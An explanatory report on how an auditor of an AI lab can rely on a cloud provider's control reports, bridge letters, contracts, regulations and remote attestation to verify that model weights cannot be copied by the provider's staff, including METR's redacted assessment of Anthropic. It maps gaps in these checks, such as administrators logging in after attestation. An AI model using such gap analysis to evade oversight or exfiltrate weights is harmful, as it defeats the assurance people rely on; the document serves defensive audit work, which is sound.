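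The logs work because browsers reject certificates that are missing from them, so an attacker who avoids the logs gets a certificate that is useless against most people. L can't force a thief to log copies of stolen model weights in the same way, because a copy that an administrator at C makes without recording it works as well as any other.

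## What the relying auditor must do before using the report

After confirming that C's report is genuine and that a competent, independent firm signed it, L's auditor still has to work out how much of L's promise the report supports. Financial auditors have long had rules for this, because many companies pay outside firms to run their payroll or look after their investments.

In the US the rules are in the PCAOB's AS 2601. Many other countries use an international counterpart, ISA 402. Hong Kong's version, HKICPA's *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization* (2009), conforms with ISA 402 as of June 2024. AS 2601 and ISA 402 are binding only for audits of financial statements, but an auditor of L's safety promises can still use most of the steps.

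### From the claim to the evidence

The auditor first decides whether the provider matters to the claim. In a financial audit, a provider matters if its services affect significant transactions, the accounting records or how the company prepares its accounts. A bank that only makes payments its customer has specifically authorized does not matter. Similarly, a supplier to L matters if anyone there could make L's promise false. C and B both matter to the promise about model weights, but V matters only if L sends it weights.

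The auditor also considers how much the customer can check for itself. If a company initiates each transaction and the provider only processes it, the company can compare the results with its own records. It has much less to compare if the provider also initiates the transactions. L keeps its own log of the encryption keys it releases, so it can check part of what C says about where L's jobs ran, but it has no record of who at C logged in to the machines.

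Under ISA 402, a provider's written confirmation may be reliable evidence if it matches the customer's independent records. Without such records, HKICPA describes the confirmation as "merely a statement" of what the provider's own records contain, and the auditor cannot rely on it alone. If V confirms in writing that it deleted a task on March 3, L's auditor needs to check the letter against evidence that V does not control.

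Next, the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked. The PCAOB accepts three sources:

- tests of the customer's own checks on the provider
- a Type 2 report, or a report on agreed procedures that describes relevant tests
- the auditor's own tests at the provider

ISA 402 also lets the auditor have another auditor do the testing. In the PCAOB's example of a customer's own checks, a company recalculates some of its payroll. If those checks are good enough, its auditor may not need to test the payroll firm's controls. But L could check every result C returns and still not know whether someone had copied the weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. For controls that exist only at C, L's auditor needs a Type 2 report or tests performed at C.

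The auditor then carefully matches each test in the report to the claim. In the invented example, C's auditor found that the login system rejected administrators who had no hardware key. This implies that administrators who *do* have a key can log in. Unless C has another control that keeps them off L's machines, a perfect result on this test suggests that L's condition, that nobody at C can log in while L's jobs run, is false. An auditor in a hurry could mistake the same result for evidence that the condition is met.

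Under ISA 402, a report with exceptions or a qualified opinion may still be useful. The relying auditor considers what failed and may discuss it with the provider's auditor if the provider agrees.

L's auditor must also test the complementary controls that C's report leaves to L. If the report carves out B, ISA 402 requires the auditor to take the same steps for B.

ISA 402 also requires the relying auditor to ask the customer's management whether the provider has reported any fraud, lawbreaking or uncorrected errors. L's auditor shouldn't assume that C's auditor would have told L, because AS 2601 doesn't direct a provider's auditor to contact customers. Under that standard, an auditor who finds fraud at a provider asks the provider's management whether it has told the affected customers. If management hasn't and refuses to, the auditor goes to the provider's audit committee and, if that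 fails, considers resigning.

Finally, the relying auditor judges what the report and their own tests together support. If they still have doubts, they can visit the provider's auditor to discuss the tests, read the audit plans and working papers, or ask through the customer for extra procedures. If the evidence is still insufficient, the relying auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

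### Full responsibility for the conclusion

Under AS 2601, the relying auditor should not cite the provider's auditor as a partial basis for their own opinion. The PCAOB reasons that the provider's auditor has not examined any part of the customer's financial statements, so the two firms cannot divide responsibility for the audit. C's auditor likewise gave an opinion on C's controls, not on L's promise. If L's auditor wrote that their conclusion rested "in part on the report of C's auditor", readers might think that both firms had vouched for the promise.

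ISA 402 also bars a relying auditor who gives a clean opinion from mentioning the provider's auditor in their report, unless the law requires it. A relying auditor who gives a modified opinion, such as a qualified one, may mention the provider's auditor to explain the problem. An auditor who makes the mention for either reason must state that it does not reduce their own responsibility.

Under the rule, readers of a clean opinion can't tell how much of it depends on another firm's work. That matters more for a safety promise than for a payroll, since nearly all the evidence about C may come from C's auditor. Brundage and colleagues want AI audit reports to describe what the auditor left out and why, including any denial of access. L's auditor could go a little further by listing the outside reports it used while still accepting full responsibility for the conclusion. AS 2601 would not forbid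 this, because it does not apply to L's safety promises.

### When several firms work on one audit

Financial auditors can share an audit in other ways. In a group audit, for example, one firm might audit the parent company while another audits a foreign subsidiary. A US lead auditor can divide responsibility with the other firm under AS 1206. Under the international standard, ISA 600, the lead auditor directs the other firm and answers for its work.

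| Standard | What the other firm examines | What the relying or lead auditor does | Who is responsible for the other firm's part of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 2601, ISA 402 | A provider's controls, often for many customers | Evaluates a report on work they did not direct | The relying auditor |
| AS 1206 | Part of the group's accounts | Tells readers that another firm audited this part and how large it is | The other firm |
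| ISA 600 | Part of the group's accounts | Directs, supervises and reviews the work | The lead auditor |

Dividing responsibility would not suit L. An auditor can tell readers that another firm audited 30 percent of a group's assets, and the audit of the other 70 percent is still useful. A promise of secrecy can't be split this way, because one leak at C breaks it however well L protects its own copies. ISA 600 doesn't fit either, because C's auditor works for C and probably finished testing before L's auditor asked for anything.

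Brundage and colleagues propose a model close to ISA 600 for AI labs. A lead auditor would coordinate specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. They would also see the results of security assessments that the lab had commissioned separately, to make sure there were no gaps in coverage between ordinary security risks and those specific to AI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could become a "front" for a subcontractor who did all the real work, and suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help. This model would make one auditor accountable for L's whole audit, but it would not give any of the subcontractors access to C's data center.

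### Standards for other kinds of assurance

ISAE 3000 is closer to L's case because it is not limited to financial audits. It would bind an accountant who agreed to use it to report on L's safety promise. Under its short rules on using another practitioner's work, the person leading the engagement must be able to get involved in that work enough to accept responsibility for the conclusion, and must evaluate whether the work is adequate for the purpose.

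ISSA 5000, a newer standard for sustainability reports, is much more detailed. The IAASB, the board that writes the international auditing and assurance standards, launched it in January 2025, and it takes effect for reporting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. It does not cover AI safety, but sustainability auditors have a similar problem, because a manufacturer's reported emissions can include those of trucking companies that it does not own and its auditor cannot inspect.

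IAASB and IESBA's *Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) describes "another practitioner" as someone who did the work for a separate engagement, in which the relying practitioner cannot be sufficiently involved. C's auditor fits this description. Before using such work, the relying practitioner must comply with the ethical rules on using it, evaluate the other firm's competence and whether the scope suits the purpose, and determine whether the evidence is adequate.

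IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) says that a practitioner can't simply rely on another's assurance report. A practitioner who knows nothing about the underlying work can't assume that it was adequate, and even adequate work may not be relevant to the new claim.

IAASB and IESBA explain that a practitioner may not use another firm's assurance work unless satisfied that the firm is independent. For a supplier outside the reporting company's group, a statement of independence in the other firm's report may be enough. Practitioners can also delay applying the independence rules to work at such suppliers until periods beginning on or after July 1, 2028.

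The IAASB gives an example of how this might work for a supplier's emissions. The practitioner knows the other firm from earlier work. They meet its senior staff online, obtain a summary of the procedures and the errors found, and hold a second call about the supplier's most important assumptions. They then decide they don't need the working papers, although they had rated the risk of error as fairly high. L's auditor could do this with C's auditor in a few days. If the two had never worked together, though, L's auditor would have good reason to ask for the working papers too.

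ISSA 5000 also covers "one-to-many" reports, where a supplier's auditor writes one report for all the supplier's customers. The IAASB modeled the idea on reports like SOC 1. A practitioner can use the report even if it is not addressed to them, but must judge whether the description of the tests and results is suitable and whether the supplier's auditor worked to an adequate standard. The practitioner does not always have to speak to that auditor, but if the auditor refuses to communicate, the practitioner will probably lack the information to judge the auditor's work and will need other evidence.

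For AI, C could commission one report of this kind to serve every lab that rents a training cluster. The examination would test whether administrators can copy a machine's memory, which the usual SOC 2 report can leave unresolved, and the report would list the machines tested. This would cost C less than a separate examination for each lab.

A practitioner can also use work that gives no assurance. In another IAASB example, someone carries out agreed checks on a water meter, including its calibration and installation, and the practitioner uses the results as evidence about water use. L's auditor could similarly use an accountant's search for old tasks in V's database.

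### Reports that don't cover the whole period

L's promise originally ran from January 1 to June 30, 2027, the same period as C's report. If L extends the promise to September 30 and wants its auditor to cover all nine months, C's report will cover only 181 of the 273 days.

Under ISA 402, the report provides less evidence if it covers less of the period under audit, if it tested a shorter period, or if more time has passed since the tests. If the testing period falls entirely outside that period, the auditor cannot use the tests to conclude that the controls worked, unless they do further procedures. C's report for 2026 would therefore help L's auditor plan the 2027 audit, but it would not be evidence that anyone followed the rules in 2027.

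Besides the length of the gap, the auditor considers how serious the risk is, how strong the original evidence was, and whether the provider has changed its systems, processes or staff. A three-month gap would be less worrying if C had changed nothing than if it had replaced the software that controls administrator access.

The customer is one source of information about changes. When the gap is significant, AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard on auditing a company's financial controls, has auditors ask the customer's management about them. Management might have noticed new contacts at the provider, new contract terms, errors, or differences in the data it receives. *Broker's and Dealer's Use of a Service Organization* (2018), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group for audit firms, suggests that auditors of securities brokers may find the standard helpful even when it does not apply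 to them. L's engineers could answer the same questions about C, though they would only know about changes they could see.

### What a bridge letter is worth

C might offer a bridge letter, also called a gap letter, to cover July to September. In it, C's management states that its controls haven't changed materially since June 30. Bridge letters usually cover a few months, until the next report is ready. C's auditor doesn't sign the letter or test management's statements, so the letter is a management representation.

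An invented calculation shows what such a letter can add. Suppose that a control was working on June 30, and that in each later month there is a 2 percent chance that it stops working for good. The chance that it still works after *t* months is *w* = 0.98^*t*. Suppose also that C would notice and disclose a fraction *d* of such failures. If C then sends a clean letter, the chance that the control still works becomes:

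*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*))

| Months since the last test | Chance the control still works, without a letter | With a clean letter, if C would disclose half of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 6 | 89% | 94% |
| 12 | 78% | 88% |

A bridge letter is useful if C would know about a failure and admit it. If C would never disclose the failure, *d* is zero and the letter adds nothing. The letter may therefore be useful evidence about a routine control, such as closing old accounts, but it is no evidence against the theft Habryka described, in which the provider's own executives are responsible.

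L's auditor can make the letter more useful by asking C to list every change to the software, staff and subcontractors for L's cluster, and could then check some of them. A statement of "no material changes" leaves C to decide what is material to all its customers. The auditor could also extend the tests, for example by comparing a list of everyone who left C between July and September with the access records.

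### Certification that lapses

Brundage and colleagues propose to deal with old evidence by making certificates expire when their assumptions stop being true. Each certificate would list those assumptions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the model to users, and define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had looked at it.

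Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and the general state of security, about once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or an incident could trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a system's configuration and the behavior of its public interface.

For L, the certificate might lapse if C moved the cluster to another building, changed the software that administrators use, or replaced B. L's auditor could then stop treating an old report as valid without waiting for somebody to ask about changes. But someone would still have to report the change. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn their auditors in advance, but L can't warn its auditor about a change that C hasn't told it about. C's contract would need to require notice of each listed change. Automated monitoring would help only with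 changes that show up in C's systems.

Choosing the triggers would also be hard. A cloud company may update its software every day, so a certificate that lapsed after every update would almost never be valid. If C itself decided which updates mattered, the certificate would have the same weakness as a bridge letter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new certification. Their scheme is a proposal and does not bind any auditor.

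### What inspectors find in practice

Auditors don't always follow these steps even when the rules bind them. Center for Audit Quality's *B/D Alert #5* (2017) lists failures that PCAOB inspectors had found in audits of securities brokers and dealers:

- The auditor obtained the provider's report but did not evaluate it.
- The auditor did not test the controls that the report left to the customer.
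- The auditor used data from the provider without considering whether anyone had tested its accuracy.
- The auditor had no evidence about controls at the provider's subcontractors.
- The auditor did not evaluate the report's period and may not have dealt adequately with a gap.

Each of these mistakes could happen in an audit of L. The list does not show how common they are, and newer inspection figures mostly cover audit deficiencies of every kind. According to PCAOB's *Annual Report on the Interim Inspection Program* (2025), inspectors found at least one deficiency in 78 of the 102 broker-dealer audits they reviewed in 2024 (76 percent). In 68 of the audits, the auditor lacked sufficient or appropriate evidence for the opinion. Revenue was the area with the most deficiencies, but few of those listed involved information from providers. In one case, an audit firm used a clearing broker's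 reports to test fees without checking whether the reports were accurate.

These rates do not describe broker-dealer audits in general, because inspectors chose 94 percent of the audits because of their risk. A deficient audit also does not mean the broker's accounts were wrong.

The overall deficiency rate for broker-dealer audits fell to 66 percent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors reviewed 103 audits by 61 firms that year (King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026)). Auditors may have improved, but the PCAOB also came under new leadership. In September 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asked whether regulators were diluting the findings on the largest firms. That question was about public company audits and is not evidence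 that the broker-dealer figures are wrong.

The PCAOB seems unlikely to modernize AS 2601 soon. The Accountant reported that the board had added the use of service organizations to its medium-term projects, but in May 2026 its new leaders dropped nearly all pending projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no project on the subject in its agenda through November 2026.

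### L's reliance on C, condition by condition

L's auditor can avoid the failures on the inspectors' list by completing a table before relying on any report. The example below covers January 1 to September 30, 2027. C supplied a SOC 2 report for January to June and a bridge letter for July to September. B's SOC 2 report also ends in June, before B installed electronic locks on L's cabinets on July 1.

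| Condition | Test | Period tested | Gap | Further action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L closes the cluster accounts of employees who leave L. | L's auditor compared every departure with the account records. | January–September | None | None |
| C removes an administrator's access within a day of the administrator leaving. | C's auditor checked 25 departures and found no exceptions. | January–June | Nobody tested July–September, and the sample could have missed some failures. | Check every departure from July to September, and ask C's auditor how many there were before July. |
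| C runs L's jobs only on approved machines. | L's auditor compared L's log of released keys with its register of machines. | January–September | Another machine might have passed itself off as an approved one. | Test how each machine proves its identity before L releases a key. |
| Nobody at C can log in to those machines or copy their memory while L's jobs run. | None. C's auditor tested only whether administrators need a hardware key. | None | The whole nine months | Have a tester try to recover a dummy file with the help of C's administrators. |
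| B opens L's cabinets only for work that L has approved. | B's auditor tested the building entrance, but not the cabinets. | None for the cabinets | The whole nine months | Test the new locks and compare their records with L's approvals. Look for camera footage from before July. |

C's bridge letter helps only with the second row. C's auditor tested the removal of access up to June, so a statement that nothing has changed since then gives L's auditor some reason to expect the same result in September. The letter doesn't help with the fourth row because nobody had tested whether C's administrators could copy the memory, and "no change since June" might mean only that they could still do it.

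A successful test of the memory protection in October would show only that the protection worked that day. L's auditor would still need C's configuration records to establish whether it had been in place since January.

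## Rights of access and the choices left when a report is not enough

L's auditor is still missing evidence, including C's configuration records, B's camera footage and a test of the memory protection on C's machines. C and B hold all of it, and the auditor works for neither. Access depends mostly on contracts, although in European finance the law requires some of the terms in those contracts.

### Who may use a provider's report

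A paragraph of the opinion normally restricts who may read C's SOC 2 report. The AICPA's usual wording permits the provider, its customers during the period, prospective customers, business partners, practitioners who serve these customers and partners, and regulators, as long as they know enough to understand the report. L's auditor qualifies as a practitioner serving a customer, but can't simply attach C's report to a public one.

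An accounting firm may show a report to someone who isn't on its list of intended readers if they sign a non-reliance letter, also called an access or release letter. The reader typically agrees that the firm did the work for somebody else and owes the reader no duty, and promises not to sue or pass the report on. In a reliance letter, the firm instead accepts a duty to a named reader, often with a cap on damages.

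L's auditor can sign a non-reliance letter and still use the tests as evidence, but may then have no claim against C's auditor if the tests were careless. If the confidentiality terms forbid any mention of the report's contents, L's auditor may be unable to explain to readers why its own conclusion is qualified.

### When outsiders can sue an auditor

If C's auditor carelessly passes a broken control and a thief then copies L's weights, C can sue the auditor under their contract. Whether L or its customers can sue the auditor for negligence depends on where they bring the case.

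New York is among the strictest places. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an audit firm had given a rubber importer 32 signed copies of the importer's certified balance sheet. A lender relied on one and lost its money. The court rejected the lender's negligence claim because it feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class," though it left auditors liable for fraud. Since *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), an outsider in New York has had to show that the accountant knew the report's particular purpose, knew that this outsider would rely on it, and did something that linked the accountant to the outsider. L would probably fail the last condition if it had never dealt with C's auditor.

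Many other states follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law. Under its rule, an auditor can be liable to a limited group of people whom the auditor intends to inform, or knows the client intends to inform. The restricted-use paragraph could help L because it names C's customers as intended readers. L's own customers would have a much weaker case. A few states have protected anyone whose reliance was foreseeable, but New Jersey, which did so in 1983, narrowed its rule by statute in 1995.

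English courts also consider the purpose of the report. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy shares. Disclaimers can also be effective. In 2015 the High Court dismissed a claim by Barclays against Grant Thornton because the firm had disclaimed responsibility to anyone but its client in the reports the bank relied on.

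These cases concern financial information, so they apply to AI safety reports only by analogy. They suggest the public should not count on winning damages if an audit of a lab turns out to be wrong.

### What the public can check in METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the public will see only what an assessor publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment* of November 2026 shows how little that can be, even when the assessor had extensive access. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

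Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence it found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

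METR used Anthropic's benchmark index to reach its main estimate of 1.9 times. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it added models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. Outsiders can test the released models but have to trust the scores for the others.

They can check much less about the causes. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but warned that this number was very uncertain. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes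 the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

Both sides agree that the redactions were extensive. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a weaker one against letting a second assessor see it in confidence.

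METR was willing to criticize the company it reviewed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold and said that the public risk report understated the acceleration of AI development. METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

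METR needs the labs' goodwill to get access. It acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that this dependence had affected an earlier pilot. METR offered companies a "silent exit," set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, but if companies can leave an assessment silently, the public can't tell whether the ones that stayed are typical.

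In October, Anthropic agreed to better terms in a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Other evaluators have weaker rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

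Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike bank inspectors, who have legal powers, METR is there by agreement.

### Asking for more evidence

The cheapest step is for L's auditor to send C questions through L, such as how many employees left C before July or whether any administrator can copy a machine's memory. The answers would be management representations unless C included records, but they might be enough to decide quickly whether a test is worth arranging. For example, if C admits that its administrators can copy the memory, nobody needs to pay a tester to confirm it.

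L's auditor could then propose agreed procedures at C. In financial audits, the PCAOB describes an arrangement in which the customer, the provider and both their auditors agree on the steps. C's auditor could carry them out, since it already knows the systems and has permission to be there. L's auditor should write the steps precisely, for example by spelling out each stage of the dummy-file test. If the instruction is only to "review memory protections," C's auditor might only read a policy.

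A site visit is better for checking physical controls, such as the new cabinet locks at B. But looking at machines reveals almost nothing about who can log in to them, so a visit to C needs time with its engineers and the configuration records.

Several customers could also share an audit. C's other lab customers presumably want to know whether its administrators can copy memory, and one team could test the mechanism for all of them. Because the labs are competitors, they would probably need an outside firm that keeps each lab's details from the others. A shared audit would be less useful for the locks on L's cabinets, which only L cares about.

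C can refuse all of these requests unless L has a contractual right to inspect. Under the PCAOB's standard, the provider chooses what kind of report to commission, though the PCAOB advises discussing it with customers where possible. L has the most leverage before it signs the lease. The contract should give L's auditor access to people, records and systems as well as the building, and allow technical tests. It should also require C to obtain the same rights from B, and treat a refusal as a material breach.

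### European rules for banks

Banks in the European Union have to negotiate rights like these. The most detailed rules come from the European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines and from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. DORA now governs their cloud and other IT services, and in July 2025 the authority proposed new guidelines that would cover only non-IT services.

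The strictest rules cover "critical or important" functions, whose failure would seriously damage a financial company's business or its compliance with the law. For these, DORA requires the contract to give the financial company, anyone it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit.

The 2019 guidelines let a bank use a provider's certificates and audit reports instead of exercising its inspection right every year, but for critical functions the bank should not rely on these documents alone over time. The guidelines set eight conditions for using them, and a European Commission regulation that supplements DORA has a very similar list. Neither binds L, but L could use the conditions to judge C's SOC 2 report.

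| Condition for the bank | What it would mean for L |
|---|---|
| It is satisfied with the audit plan. | L sees what C's auditor intends to test. |
| The report covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified. | The report covers L's cluster and the memory protection. |
| It assesses each report thoroughly and checks that it is not out of date. | L reads the tests and checks for changes since June. |
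| Future reports will cover the key systems and controls. | C can't drop L's cluster from next year's report. |
| It is satisfied with the auditor's competence. | L checks the firm's skills and whether anyone has rechecked its evidence. |
| The auditor follows recognized standards and tests whether key controls work. | L needs a Type 2 report, not a Type 1. |
| It has a contractual right to request a wider scope, within reason. | L can ask C to add a memory test. |
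| It keeps a contractual right to do its own audits. | L can send its auditor even if it usually relies on the report. |

C's report fails the second condition because nobody tested the memory protection. The last two are the most useful to copy because they give the customer a remedy when it finds such a gap.

Both sets of rules also allow pooled audits, which several customers organize together and carry out themselves or through a firm they appoint. Each bank is still responsible for its own risks, and the auditors must have the right skills for a technically complex service. European banks and insurers in the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group have audited large cloud companies this way.

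### Why cloud companies resist individual inspections

Cloud companies object that thousands of customers can't all send inspectors. The visits would disrupt the service and weaken security by letting more outsiders into the data center, and one customer's tests might expose or interrupt another's systems. They also argue that an inspector learns little from seeing the machines, because the cloud spreads a customer's data across many of them.

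European supervisors accepted much of this but kept the right to inspect. Pooled audits and existing reports reduce the number of visits, and the 2019 guidelines require reasonable notice except in an emergency. If an audit would endanger other customers, DORA lets the parties agree on another form of assurance, but it does not let a cloud company use other contract terms or internal policies to obstruct the right to inspect.

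This seems a fair compromise, and the objections are weaker for a frontier lab than for an ordinary bank. L leases a cluster in known cabinets, so an inspector would know which machines to examine. C also has far fewer customers with training clusters than with websites. Other customers are still at risk if they share C's network or administrator accounts.

DORA also gives EU supervisors direct power over the providers they designate as critical. In November 2025 they named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the data center operators Equinix and Digital Realty. Supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect their premises and impose daily penalties on those that refuse. But the supervisors examine risks to the financial system, and L's auditor has no right to their findings.

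A European bank that uses L's model for a critical function could help indirectly, because it would need audit rights over L and, in many cases, over the subcontractors that support the service. L would then have to ask C for those rights. They would apply to the machines running the bank's service but might not cover the cluster where L trains its next model.

### What AI law requires

The main AI laws give L's auditor much less help. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also relies mainly on developers' disclosures. Neither law gives an auditor the right to inspect a lab's cloud company or annotation vendors.

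California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits of developers. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and be able to shut down those customers' computing jobs. It would not have let a developer's auditor examine an operator's administrators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to a model and its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluations of these models, with some exceptions. None of these provisions gives L's private auditor a right of access to C or V.

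The most detailed American proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of June 2, 2026. Under it, a federal center would license "independent verification organizations." A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hire one within a year of enactment and again every six months after that. The verifier would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was adequate.

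The developer would have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the work. Refusing could cost it up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose narrow security and confidentiality rules, but the verifier would have to describe any material limit on access in its report.

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft is not binding, and if enacted it would not give the verifier a right to enter a supplier's premises. It puts the duty to provide access only on the developer. It mentions contractors in the part on the developer's internal controls, which the verifier would assess partly on how senior staff ensure that contractors comply. L might have to hand over the reports it had received from C and V, but it couldn't grant access to machines it had no right to open. A lab that owned its data centers couldn't refuse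 access for that reason, so the same law could produce a much deeper audit of Google than of L.

The public might not see verifiers' reports either, because they would go to the federal center and the draft exempts them from freedom of information requests. The draft would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had audited, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The center could revoke a careless verifier's license, but people harmed by the carelessness would usually have no claim against the verifier.

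The draft would also bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, which could displace parts of SB 53. Both the verification rules and the bar on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

### Qualifying or withholding the conclusion

If C refuses the memory test and no law or contract requires C to allow it, L's auditor has to decide how much they can still conclude. They have good evidence that L's register is complete and that L encrypts every copy before it reaches C's storage, but none about whether C's administrators can copy the weights from memory.

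If C had lost only the access records for one week in August, the auditor could give a qualified conclusion that the promise held "except for" that week, for which they had no evidence. But the missing memory test affects the whole nine months and the main way someone at C could read the weights. The auditor should therefore give no conclusion on the promise that nobody at C can read them. An adverse conclusion would require evidence that somebody could.

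L might instead ask the auditor for a conclusion on a narrower claim, such as "L encrypts every copy of its weights before it reaches C's storage." The auditor could honestly give a clean conclusion on that claim, but L's customers might mistake it for a conclusion on the original promise. The report should therefore state that nobody tested C's access to the memory.

It is better to learn of a refusal before accepting the work. Under ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, accountants should take on an engagement only if they expect to be able to get the evidence they need. If the client itself imposes a limit that would force them to withhold a conclusion, they must normally decline. An AI evaluator not bound by the standard can follow the same rule by asking for C's written consent to the memory test before signing with L.

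## Checking outsourced computing directly

L's auditor had to withhold a conclusion because C refused to let a tester try to copy the memory of its machines. The chips in those machines can provide some of the missing evidence by reporting what software they are running, without help from C's staff. An auditor can also compare the computing power L had with the work L declares, or rerun samples of that work.

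### Remote attestation step by step

In remote attestation, a machine sends a signed statement about its own software, which someone far away can check. L could use this to make sure that C runs its jobs only on approved machines. As Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), it works like this:

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
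2. When the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to L's own program. These hashes are called measurements. Changing a single line of code would change them.
3. L sends the machine a random number that it has never used before. C can't send back an old reply, because the reply would contain the wrong number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, L's number and a new public key that the protected software created when it started.
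5. L checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If everything matches, L uses the new public key to encrypt the key to its weights, so that only the software described in the report can read it.

L's auditor needs to know where the expected values came from. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the auditor can compile it and compute the expected hash independently. Otherwise the auditor may learn that the machine is running the same software as last week without learning what that software does.

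### What the signature proves

A valid report shows that a genuine processor measured the expected software at start-up and then answered L's challenge. L can save the reports, so an auditor who arrives in October can still check January's signatures against L's record of the numbers it sent.

The report does not show that the approved software is safe. If the software includes a remote login service, for example, an administrator could log in and change the program after the processor has signed the report. Someone the auditor trusts therefore has to read the software and look for ways that people could get in or data could get out.

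The signature also doesn't show who holds the machine. A processor would give the same reply from L's cabinet as from a building L has never heard of. The signature doesn't show whether the weights are also held elsewhere, either. If an administrator copied them to a disk last year, every report from the approved machines would still be valid, so L needs to keep its register of copies.

L also has to trust the chip maker to protect its certification keys and write sound firmware, since the lowest layers are closed to outsiders. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection. Relying on them not to collude is reasonable if C buys its processors from Intel or AMD, but less so if the cloud company designs the chips itself, as Google does with its TPUs.

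### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing stops C's administrators from reading the memory of an approved machine, which attestation alone doesn't do. It runs the software in an enclave, an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. Even the hypervisor, the software that C uses to divide a machine among customers, can't read the enclave's contents.

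AI models complicate this because the weights have to travel from the main processor to a GPU or another accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two solutions. In one, the accelerator has its own enclave and switches off debugging features, such as memory dumps, that could expose the weights. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support this. In the other, the accelerator has no enclave of its own, so the designers attach it to one on the main processor.

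The paper covers only inference, in which a finished model answers prompts, and leaves out the connections between accelerators. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues, who had used a single H100, still described confidential clusters of many machines as their next milestone. L's auditor should therefore ask whether C has switched the protection on for every machine and whether the protection covers the links between them.

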